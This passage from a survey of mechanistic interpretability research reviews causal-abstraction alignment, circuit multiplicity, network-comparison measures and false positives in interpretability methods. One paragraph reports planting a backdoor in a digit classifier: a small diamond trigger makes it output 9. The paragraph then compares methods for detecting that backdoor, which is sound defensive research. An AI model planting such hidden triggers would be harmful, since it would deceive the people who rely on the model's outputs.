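*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows why alignments need to be restricted. It proves that, under certain assumptions, every network implements every algorithm for its task if alignment maps can be any reversible functions within each layer. The five assumptions are that the network solves the task; that there are at most countably many inputs, as with text; that different inputs lead to different hidden states in every layer; that, in every layer, each possible output results from at least one hidden state; and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to accommodate the algorithm's variables.

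The assumptions suggest how such a map can work. Since each hidden state identifies its input, the map can look up the values of the algorithm's variables for that input and write them into separate coordinates. An interchange then creates a new combination of coordinates, which may not correspond to any input. The map's inverse can send it to a hidden state that gives whatever output the algorithm requires. The match contains no information about how the network computes, because the map itself supplies the values of the algorithm's variables. The theorem does not cover f and g, because each sends some different inputs to the same hidden state. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost surely satisfy the corresponding assumption before training, if one ignores rounding.

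They then tested whether such maps could be learned in practice. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100%. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task. They could still be aligned with the algorithm after full training, though less accurately than before it.

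The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. On the task of comparing two pairs, the most flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained network. For one algorithm, which copies the first object and computes everything else at the end, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

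A possible reply is that a genuine alignment should generalise to new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, accuracy was low. This test exposes some spurious alignments, but the maps in the main experiments succeeded on unseen sentences with familiar names, so whether a map passes depends on which new inputs are tested.

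Geiger and colleagues reply that implementation was always relative to a class of translations, and that the choice of class should depend on what one wants from an explanation, especially generalisation and prediction. Much research assumes that linear maps suffice. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear form, although small recurrent networks provided clear examples. Besides a successful match, they require that an internal representation carry information about some property, that the system use that information, and that the representation be capable of being wrong.

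### Linear maps can also mislead

Requiring the maps to be linear does not guarantee that the network uses the information. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron with this direction and make it look as if the subject's gender determined whether the verb was singular or plural.

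For example, suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, s and d. The model writes "are" when s is positive and "is" when s is negative, while d records gender and doesn't affect the output. The state (s, d) is (−0.5, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (−0.5, 1) for "The woman next to the counter", so the model continues both with "is". The same state can be described by u = s + d and w = s − d, which is a rotation by 45 degrees and a change of scale. The man's sentence has u = −1.5 and w = 0.5, and the woman's has u = 0.5. Copying u from the woman's sentence into the man's gives u = w = 0.5, so s = 0.5 and the verb becomes "are". The intervention has moved information from d into s, which the model never does on its own.

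Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. In practice, they use rotations followed by a linear map on two coordinates, and make gender appear to control verb number in Pythia-1B.

A more worrying case involves an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed, in which a model adds two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry a one. Interchange interventions on a two-dimensional subspace of Llama 3.1 8B changed the tens digit as this algorithm predicts. But removing the subspace reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally use the subspace, but not proof, because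 the model may have compensated for the loss. As further evidence, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, whereas the corresponding directions for genuine subject-verb agreement could be aligned.

Sutter and colleagues object to joining two causally unrelated directions, whether or not either is otherwise inactive. An earlier debate concerned the special case of inactive directions. Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention is misleading if it exploits a direction with no effect on the output, and Wu and colleagues replied that faithful representations can also overlap with such directions. Sutter and colleagues give conditions they consider sufficient for directions to be causally unrelated, but not a complete definition. They consider passing an intervention test under a linear map necessary but not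 sufficient for a faithful explanation.

### Identifying states by their responses to interventions

Instead of testing a proposed algorithm, one can merge internal states that respond alike to interventions. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, by Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma, does this to ask what a simulated brain would have to share with a real one, but the definition applies to any finite deterministic system. Two states x and x′ are equivalent if

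ρ(x)(i, w, J) = ρ(x′)(i, w, J)

for every permitted intervention i, every sequence of later inputs w and every permitted set J of variables to read. Here ρ(x)(i, w, J) is the resulting sequence of readings from the state x. If the only interventions are ordinary inputs and the only reading is the output, the classes are those of Myhill and Nerode.

In the machine that finds parity by counting to four, whether two states count as the same depends on what the investigator may read and change. Suppose the machine stores its count in two bits, p and q. The bit p gives the parity and flips on every 1, while q flips only when a 1 arrives and p is already 1. Setting either bit by hand never lets q influence p. The counts 0 and 2, which differ only in q, therefore remain equivalent under these interventions as long as the investigator reads only the output. They become distinguishable if the investigator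 may also read q or copy q into p.

Kanai and Ma compare three systems with the same outputs. The first stores two bits, x and y, and repeatedly replaces x with y, and y with the exclusive-or of x and the current input. The second is an unfolded version of the first, with separate components for the two bits at every time step. The third is a lookup table that stores the right output for every sequence of inputs. Holding y at 0 throughout a run takes an intervention on one component of the first system, but a coordinated change to many components of the second. Since no one-to-one matching of interventions preserves this structure, these two systems count as different, and the lookup table counts as different from both.

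This conclusion would be weaker if a coordinated change could count as one intervention. Kanai and Ma hold that the system's own physical organisation determines which interventions are permitted, but they leave open how to choose the level of detail. They also note that the uniqueness and minimality results for input-output behaviour do not directly apply to their definition.

One definition of sameness matches the states, inputs, interventions and readings of two systems one to one. Under this definition, a rescaled network can count as the same, because "set the neuron to 1" in f can match "set the neuron to 2" in h. But if the matching can also swap inputs, f and g count as the same too, since g(a, b) = f(b, a). To distinguish them, the matching must pair a with a and b with b.

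### Recovering an abstraction without proposing it first

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, ask when a low-level system determines its high-level variables. They assume that many low-level variables influence one another through a few hidden factors. For example, if each of three neurons influences the same three later neurons, a single factor can account for all nine connections. They prove that, under this assumption, a causal model of the factors is an abstraction of the low-level system for any probability distribution of the external inputs.

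The connections alone may fit several sets of factors, so Saulus and colleagues add an anchor assumption. It roughly requires each factor to have some low-level variables that influence only that factor and some that only that factor influences. The investigator need not know in advance which variables these are. Under this and further assumptions, the factors and the causal model that connects them are unique up to simple reparameterisations. This still allows the difference between f and h, where D is the neuron's value in one network and half the neuron's value in the other.

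## Experiments on networks whose mechanism is known or can be enumerated

A network that passes a test for one algorithm may also pass it for many others. If the network is small enough, researchers can try every candidate algorithm and count the ones that pass. They can also build networks that run a known algorithm and check whether a method gives the right answer about them.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

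In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then looked in two ways for explanations made of logic gates, such as AND and OR.

The circuit-first strategy begins with a part of the network that can do the whole task. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible part with all other neurons and connections deleted, and kept those that still gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then went through each of these circuits layer by layer and tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate. For each neuron, they looked for a threshold that divides its values into 0s and 1s, and a gate that predicts the 0 or 1 from the values of the neuron's parents. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of about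 536 interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in total.

The algorithm-first strategy begins with a formula and looks for its intermediate values inside the network. A mapping assigns each intermediate value to a group of neurons, and it is perfect if every interchange intervention on these neurons has the effect the formula predicts. The researchers tried two formulas: "at least one input is 1, and not both", and "the first input is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse". Both formulas fitted the same network, with 159 perfect mappings in total.

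XOR has only four possible inputs, so a longer protocol would not resolve this. If the record contains only the answer, 0 or 1, each of the 85 circuits is trace equivalent to the full network on all four inputs. Recording the exact output would probably distinguish many of the circuits, but it would not help in choosing between the two formulas, since both describe the same network.

The totals overstate the disagreement because some explanations restate others. In a second network of the same size, the researchers tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain depth. Four fitted, with 12 mappings in total. One is "not both, and at least one", and another is "not (both or neither)". The mappings for these two use the same neurons, so the formulas differ only in which of a neuron's values they call 1. The other two formulas are a similar pair. Both compute XOR and then needlessly check again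 that at least one input is 1. If we ignore which value is called 1, two formulas and six mappings remain.

Some of the circuit-first interpretations are also hard to tell apart. The paper lists 24 interpretations of one circuit in this second network, and two of them differ only in the gate they assign to one neuron. The neuron's parents compute "not both" and "neither". In one interpretation the neuron negates "not both", and in the other it outputs 1 only when both parents are 0. These gates disagree only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true, which no input can produce.

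Other interpretations on the list do differ in substance. The same neuron has three levels of activity: lowest when exactly one input is 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when both are 1. Its activity indicates whether the inputs are equal if the threshold is 0.151, and whether both are 1 if the threshold is 0.397.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the counts with many other small networks, changing one condition at a time.

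| What changed | Circuit-first interpretations | Algorithm-first mappings |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per hidden layer, from 2 to 5 | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Gates learned at once, from 1 to 6 | Fell up to 4 gates, then no clear change | Fell up to 4 gates, then no clear change |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Mean rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
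| Training to a lower loss | Fewer at a loss of 0.1, otherwise no change | Slightly fewer formulas at 10⁻⁵ or below |
| Less balanced training data | Rose | No significant change |

In the experiment on size, fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit-first interpretation. These counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that contained most of the network. Noise reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but each remaining circuit had about seven times as many interpretations. Several explanations also fitted untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate.

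The researchers considered preferring the simplest explanation, but neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the choice to one. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

To look beyond logic gates, they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last layers, which are as small as the XOR network, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. The ambiguity therefore persists with realistic data, but the part they searched was tiny. The trends in the table also have opposing implications for language models, which are far larger than these networks but learn far more tasks.

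### The same question in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from the simpler question of who the main character is.

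In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

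Such alternatives were more common when the model only slightly favoured the right answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases below a confidence threshold and in 4 of 13 above it, although Yavuz chose the threshold after seeing some of the data. Whether a group of neurons looks indispensable therefore seems to depend partly on how close the output already is to changing. The study supports the view that the ambiguity carries over to language models, but it covers only neurons that Yavuz had selected in advance, and it tests which neurons can change an answer rather than which algorithm produces it.

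However, circuits with different parts need not be rival explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words by copying the word that had followed it before. The researchers varied only how common the words were. Their search procedure removed a connection if replacing its value with one from a scrambled sequence hardly changed the output.

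The circuits for common and rare words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with words from the other ranges. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most ranges kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one range also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one member of a class of interchangeable circuits, and that a difference in structure is not enough to show that the mechanisms differ.

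To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memorised pairs. In six models that demonstrably used different components for the two rules, the tests showed that the circuits differed in both structure and function. Such tests have to be strict about which connections they keep. Researchers often keep all the outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, but doing so here raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the pattern.

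*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite result for a different set of circuits, which were not interchangeable when measured functionally. The number of circuits that reproduce a behaviour therefore does not reliably indicate the number of mechanisms, and researchers have to test in each case whether the circuits are interchangeable.

### Comparing networks through their variants

Sun and Toneva get around this ambiguity by comparing whole families of networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents an algorithm called Congruity, which estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without anyone having to find it. The algorithm uses variants of each network, which are other networks that should have the same interpretation.

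1. Make a variant of each network.
2. Run all the networks on the same inputs and collect their hidden vectors.
3. Count 1 if the first network's vectors are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the second network, and 0 otherwise. The distance is d_repr, the error that remains after the best linear map.
4. Make the same comparison with the two networks exchanged.
5. Repeat this n times, add all the counts to get s, and return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

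If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be no closer to it than the other network is. Each comparison then gives 1 about half the time, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If the interpretations are clearly different, each network is always closer to its own variant than to the other network, so s/n is 2 and the score is 0. For example, if the counts over 20 rounds are 16 for one network and 14 for the other, s/n is 1.5 and the score is 0.5.

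The score can mislead because it depends only on the sum of the two counts. Suppose one network's variants are nearly identical, and the other's are scattered around them, farther from one another than from the central cluster. The comparison then always gives 1 for the first network and 0 for the second, so the score is a perfect 1 even though the two families do not overlap. Looking at the two counts separately would reveal the problem.

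Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 contains each number exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checks whether any two counts are equal.

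They compiled each algorithm into a transformer, using a programming language designed for this purpose. For each algorithm, they then trained 100 ordinary transformers to respond to interventions as the compiled one does. These variants had two to six layers and vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers.

Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and only 0.01 between sorting algorithms and the two that look for duplicates. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so they behaved very similarly, but their hidden vectors still revealed which kind of algorithm they used.

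Two features of the test limit this conclusion. The outputs were not identical, since two networks that are 96% accurate can disagree on up to 8% of inputs. Training also pushed all variants of an algorithm to carry the same intermediate values, which probably made their hidden vectors more alike. Networks that had learned the same algorithm independently might have scored lower.

The next test used GPT-2 and Pythia language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was indirect-object identification, which means completing a sentence with the right name, as in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and that the Pythia models share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with values from a sentence with the names swapped.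 They then compared hidden vectors on 200 sentences.

The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between families was 0.13. If such scores are reliable, researchers could interpret a small model, such as Pythia-160M in this test, and apply the result to a large one, such as Pythia-2.8B. But models in a family also share their training data and much of their design, so the scores may reflect those similarities as well as a common algorithm. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which the researchers could not explain.

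In the last test, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2: predicting the next token of ordinary text, and naming a word's part of speech after a few examples. They expected the two to be most alike when the next token depends mainly on grammar. The score for all tokens was 0.48. Scores for articles and prepositions did not differ significantly from this, but scores for sentence-ending punctuation and closing brackets or quotation marks were clearly higher. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the theory behind Congruity assumes that two networks have nearly the same outputs on a shared task, while here the tasks and the outputs are different.

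Congruity requires some prior knowledge of the circuit, because it makes variants of a trained model by changing only components that do not matter. Sun and Toneva point out that finding these components is much easier than finding a smallest circuit, since researchers can check them one at a time. But components that can be removed individually may be essential together. If two neurons always have the same value and the output uses the larger of the two, removing both may change the answer even though removing either one does not. The choice of permitted changes also determines the level of abstraction at which Congruity compares the networks.

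The algorithm also reads hidden vectors, so it needs a protocol that records them and cannot infer a mechanism from outputs alone. The first test suggests that hidden vectors can distinguish mechanisms that are hard to tell apart by their outputs, even when nobody has described those mechanisms.

### A replacement part that computes differently

Some methods explain a network by replacing its layers with simpler parts. One such part, a transcoder, predicts a layer's output from its input using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If the prediction is accurate, researchers may take the features as an account of what the layer does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, gives an example where that conclusion is wrong.

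The layer in the example computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two ReLU neurons per number: |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input in the training data, a vector p with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to p and outputs p, although the layer itself processes p the same way as any other input.

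The feature appears because training rewards the transcoder for keeping few features active. Reproducing p takes three ordinary features but only one special feature. For example, relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) equals 1 on p and 0 on most other training inputs, and adding its value to the first three outputs reproduces p. But on the input (3, 0, 0), which lies outside the training range, it wrongly adds 1 to the second and third outputs. In Olah's experiments, such features formed only with both the repetition and the reward for sparsity.

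Olah proposes comparing slopes as well as outputs. If the first number in p increases slightly, only the first output of the real layer changes, while the special feature changes all three. The Jacobian is the table of all such slopes, and Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. Calculating the whole table would take a lot of computation, so the method compares the effects of small changes in random directions. With this penalty, the special feature disappeared, although some of the ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

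This remedy uses only the layer's input-output behaviour, because the slopes depend only on the function the layer computes. It works because the transcoder and the layer agree on the training data but compute different functions. They resemble max(a, b) and max(a, b) + relu(a − 100), which a longer protocol can separate. Matching Jacobians would not tell the networks f and g apart, because they have the same slopes everywhere except on the crease, where neither has a well-defined slope.

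Olah expects the problem to be limited in practice because each transcoder must reproduce the network's state after a single step. For example, two sorting algorithms that agree on the contents of memory after every operation are probably the same algorithm. The note does not test the remedy on language models, and Olah asks readers to treat all its claims with low confidence. Language models probably spread features over many shared neurons, which would blur the Jacobian, so matching it perfectly may not be desirable.

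### Explanations of random networks

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a false-positive problem, since many of its methods find explanations even in networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found places in its brain whose signals predicted the photographs' emotional content, because the analyses did not correct for the number of comparisons.

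Images that highlight the pixels important to a network's decision can look just as plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal vectors into features, find apparently meaningful features in random transformers. These patterns are not simply artefacts of the methods, because a random network still transforms its input and preserves much of the information in it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values, can find this information even though the network never learned to use it.

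To correct for this, Méloux and colleagues propose also applying each method to many random copies of the network. If b out of B random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). With the 20 copies they used, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the trained network does better than all 20.

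They tested probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing in every layer, but in no layer did they do significantly better on the trained model than on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed this test only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes for the location of places passed in the final layers, even though the random copies kept the trained model's word embeddings.

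Passing it rules out only one alternative, which Méloux and colleagues call "a very low bar for interpretability". As a more general solution, they propose treating explanations as statistical estimates. The researcher specifies which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. An interpretability method is then a function from a finite set of recorded runs to an explanation, and the task is identifiable if only one explanation has the smallest expected error. This is close to defining an explanation over a protocol and a trace, except that the questions are a random sample and the records can include internal values and interventions.

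Another of Yavuz's experiments shows a limitation of comparing selected neurons with random ones. A model with 600 million parameters answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons had similar effects on new questions. But replacing their values with values from other questions changed almost nothing, because they were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about which city was the capital.

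## Experiments that keep behaviour fixed while the weights differ

Congruity compares networks by their hidden vectors, which depend partly on how each network happens to be parameterised. Researchers find out which measurements depend on the parameterisation by holding behaviour fixed while the weights differ. Some rewrite a trained network so that it computes the same function with different weights. Others train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights, which gives similar but rarely identical behaviour.

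### Rotating the hidden vectors of one model

Kim's pruning test rewrote a network by rescaling its queries and keys, which changed the ranking of attention heads. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) applies the same idea to the common question of how many directions in hidden vectors carry more than noise.

A model's hidden vectors for a passage of text form a matrix with one row per token and one column per coordinate. The eigenvalues of its covariance matrix show how much the vectors vary along each of their main directions. Parallel analysis, a standard statistical method, compares these eigenvalues with those from many shuffled copies of the matrix. It shuffles each column independently, which keeps the column's values but breaks the links between columns. It then counts the leading directions, stopping at the first whose eigenvalue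 does not exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones.

A function-preserving rotation of the hidden vectors also leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, but it changes the values in each column and therefore the shuffled reference. Karasan proves that the shuffled covariance matrix is, on average, the diagonal of the original one. Shuffling keeps the variance of each coordinate, which depends on the choice of coordinates, and averages the covariances to zero.

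For example, suppose two-dimensional vectors vary only along one line, with variance 1. If the line is the first axis, the second column is constant, so shuffling doesn't change the covariance matrix. The largest eigenvalue is 1 before and after shuffling, so parallel analysis counts no directions. If we rotate the vectors by 45 degrees, each coordinate has variance ½, and the two are perfectly correlated. The largest eigenvalue is still 1, but shuffling lowers it to about ½ if there are enough rows, so parallel analysis counts one direction.

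No cleverer way of shuffling solves this problem. Karasan considers references built only from the matrix itself and proves that none of them can have all three of these properties:

- It keeps the exact set of values in every coordinate.
- It rotates along with the data.
- It changes the covariance matrix.

If a reference keeps the set of values along each coordinate axis and also rotates with the data, it must keep the set of values along every direction, because any direction can become an axis. These sets together determine the set of row vectors, so the reference can only reorder the rows, which leaves every covariance unchanged. A reference made by shuffling each coordinate independently does not rotate with the data, and one made by drawing random Gaussian vectors with the same total variance does not keep the values along each axis. The theorem assumes that every rotation preserves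 the function. This holds for models with RMSNorm, but not for those with the older LayerNorm, for which Karasan constructs a separate example.

The experiments used five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, five rotations of each, and three sets of questions, for 75 comparisons in total. To judge whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, Karasan used the directions that parallel analysis selected. The rotated models produced the same tokens as the originals on ten test prompts, but in the median comparison, rotation changed the number of directions for 79% of passages and the verdict for 26%. The changes in number were usually small, with a median of 2 compared with a typical original count of 39.

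Karasan ran two controls to help locate the cause. Because shuffling is random, the first repeated the analysis with a new random seed and no rotation. This changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the 1,200 verdicts. The usual procedure also rescales each coordinate to the same variance, a step that itself depends on the coordinates. The second control therefore only centred the data, so that the eigenvalues were the same before and after rotation and only the reference could differ. In this version, rotation changed 1,141 of 1,200 counts.

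The 26% figure arises partly because Karasan set the threshold for a verdict on the original model and did not adjust it after rotation. A comparison that needs no threshold was more stable. When Karasan paired each passage containing the evidence with one lacking it, rotation changed which passage scored higher in a median of 10% of pairs.

Scores based on inner products between hidden vectors avoid the problem, because applying a rotation R to the matrix of hidden vectors X leaves those products unchanged: (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Two such scores changed by less than one part in ten million under rotation. The better one ranked a passage with evidence above one without it 71.2% of the time, against 70.3% for parallel analysis. The probability that the model assigned to the right answer, which requires no access to its internals, achieved 68.9%, so looking inside the model added little on this task.

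### Comparing functions through their weights

A measure can also use the weights directly and still be unaffected by reparameterisation. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure, called tensor similarity, for networks that compute polynomials. Their basic component is a bilinear layer, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs instead of applying relu to one. The layer's output is a weighted sum of these products.

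Suppose that one such network computes a² − b² as (a + b)(a − b), with a single hidden unit, and another computes it as a·a − b·b, with two. For each network, we can write down a table of coefficients, in which the entry in row i and column j belongs to input i from the first sum times input j from the second:

| Network | a·a | a·b | b·a | b·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)(a − b) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
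| a·a − b·b | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The cosine similarity of these two rows is 2/(2√2), or about 0.71, although the functions are identical. The difference comes from the terms −ab and +ba, which cancel in the output. Symmetrisation replaces each coefficient with the average over all orders of its inputs, so both middle entries become 0 and the rows match.

Tensor similarity is the cosine similarity after symmetrisation:

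sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

The similarity measure lies between −1 and 1, and for single-layer models it equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues choose the inner product ⟨A, B⟩ so that it equals the average of A(x)·B(x) over inputs x drawn from a standard normal distribution. The measure therefore compares the models' behaviour, even though it is calculated from their weights. Using the weights makes it possible to average over infinitely many inputs without running the models on any of them.

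Such a measure cannot distinguish between different ways of computing the same function, by the factorisation argument. It gives (a + b)(a − b) and a·a − b·b a similarity of 1, so it does not verify that two networks have what the paper calls "identical internal logic".

For deeper models, symmetrising all the coefficients at once takes too much computation, so the method symmetrises each layer separately. A similarity of 1 still implies the same function up to scale, but models that compute the same function can now score below 1. For example, one model with two bilinear layers can compute abcd as (ab)(cd) and another as (ac)(bd). Their first layers have no products in common, so the layer-by-layer calculation gives a similarity of 0. Whether the measure ignores a difference in mechanism therefore depends on whether the difference lies within one layer or across several.

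One experiment followed a single bilinear layer as it learned to add numbers modulo 113. Networks trained on this task often "grok", meaning that they first memorise the training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. Comparing saved copies of the network revealed three phases, corresponding to the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. The network kept changing after it reached perfect accuracy on new examples, so copies with the same accuracy could still compute different functions.

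In a second experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor in a network that reads house numbers by adding a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelling them 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 81%. The researchers measured how clearly each method separated copies of the network saved before and after this training by subtracting the average similarity between the two groups from the average similarity within them.

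| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs gave the clearest signal once the protocol included the right inputs. Tensor similarity doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance, but it does not apply to ordinary networks because ReLU and softmax are not polynomials. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues think no comparable measure is feasible to compute for such networks.

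The choice of a normal distribution also matters. In a test with nine kinds of input, the correlation between tensor similarity and the actual similarity of outputs was above 0.9 for eight of them. It was 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four input values was always −10. Many weights did not affect the outputs for these inputs but still counted in the measure.

### Retraining a network to make its weights readable

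One can train a second network whose parameterisation is easier to read, instead of designing a measure that ignores the parameterisation. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* does this for transformers that classify a new point from labelled examples in their input. When the task's symmetries were imposed on every layer, each trained weight matrix was close to a simple pattern described by two numbers, one for features and one for labels.

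This pattern translates into a short algorithm. At each layer, for every example, the algorithm weights the other examples by how similar their features and labels are to that example's. It then adds the weighted average of their features to the example's own, and does the same for the labels. Under suitable conditions, repeating this step moves the classes further apart and moves the new point towards the right class.

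The constrained networks behaved very much like ordinary ones. After averaging over five training runs, the two kinds of network agreed on the predicted probability of the right class with an R² above 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their sensitivities to small changes in the new point had a correlation above 0.95, and their sensitivities to individual examples had a correlation of about 0.8. The short algorithm matched the unconstrained network's outputs with an R² of about 0.9.

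The paper concludes that the constraint changes the parameterisation but not the learned algorithm. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because predictions and sensitivities depend only on the function, so they would match just as well if the ordinary transformer computed nearly the same function with a different algorithm. The experiment does show that a network with this readable mechanism can reproduce most of the behaviour.

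### Cores that recur across training runs

In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, Joshua Schiffman compares networks that were not constrained to agree. Schiffman looks in a layer for an algorithmic core, a small set of directions that the network needs for a task.

Schiffman's method starts with two matrices. H contains the layer's hidden vectors for many inputs, minus their average, and J contains the slopes of the task's outputs with respect to those vectors. The singular value decomposition of HJᵀ ranks directions by how much the hidden vectors vary along them and how strongly that variation affects the output. This resembles the interaction basis of Bushnaq and colleagues, but Schiffman adds a causal test. The core is sufficient if the network still performs the task with only the core, and necessary if removing the core reduces performance to about chance.

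The simplest experiment used sequences built from four symbols. Each symbol repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next one in a fixed cycle. The sequence is a Markov chain because these probabilities depend only on the current symbol. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers to predict the next symbol, starting from different random weights. Their final weights were almost unrelated, but each transformer had a core with 3 dimensions out of 64. Keeping only the core left accuracy at 74.8%, just below the maximum of 75%, while removing it reduced accuracy to about 25%, which is chance.

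The three cores lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces, at angles of 76 to 89 degrees. That is about as expected by chance, since random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space are also nearly orthogonal. The cores still carried almost the same information. Canonical correlation analysis compares two cores by finding the pair of coordinate combinations, one from each core, that correlate best, then a second such pair and a third. The three correlations averaged about 0.98, which Schiffman describes as near 0.99.

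The first two correlations are weak evidence on their own. In a control with twelve transformers, random three-dimensional subspaces had average correlations of 0.89 and 0.65 for the first two pairs. Only the third pair clearly distinguished the cores from random subspaces, with a correlation of 0.95 for the cores and 0.16 for the random subspaces.

Schiffman then fitted a matrix that predicts the core's next state from its current one. The matrix's eigenvalues do not depend on the coordinates, as in Kalman's theorem. For all three networks, they were close to 0.75 + 0.25i, 0.75 − 0.25i and 0.5. The Markov chain has these same three eigenvalues, plus the eigenvalue 1 that every Markov chain has.

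Someone without access to the hidden vectors could find the same eigenvalues. If a network's predicted probabilities are accurate, its predictions after each of the four symbols form the chain's transition matrix, which determines the eigenvalues. The internal analysis also shows that the network stores this information in a three-dimensional space and that its predictions depend on it.

### Different solutions to modular addition

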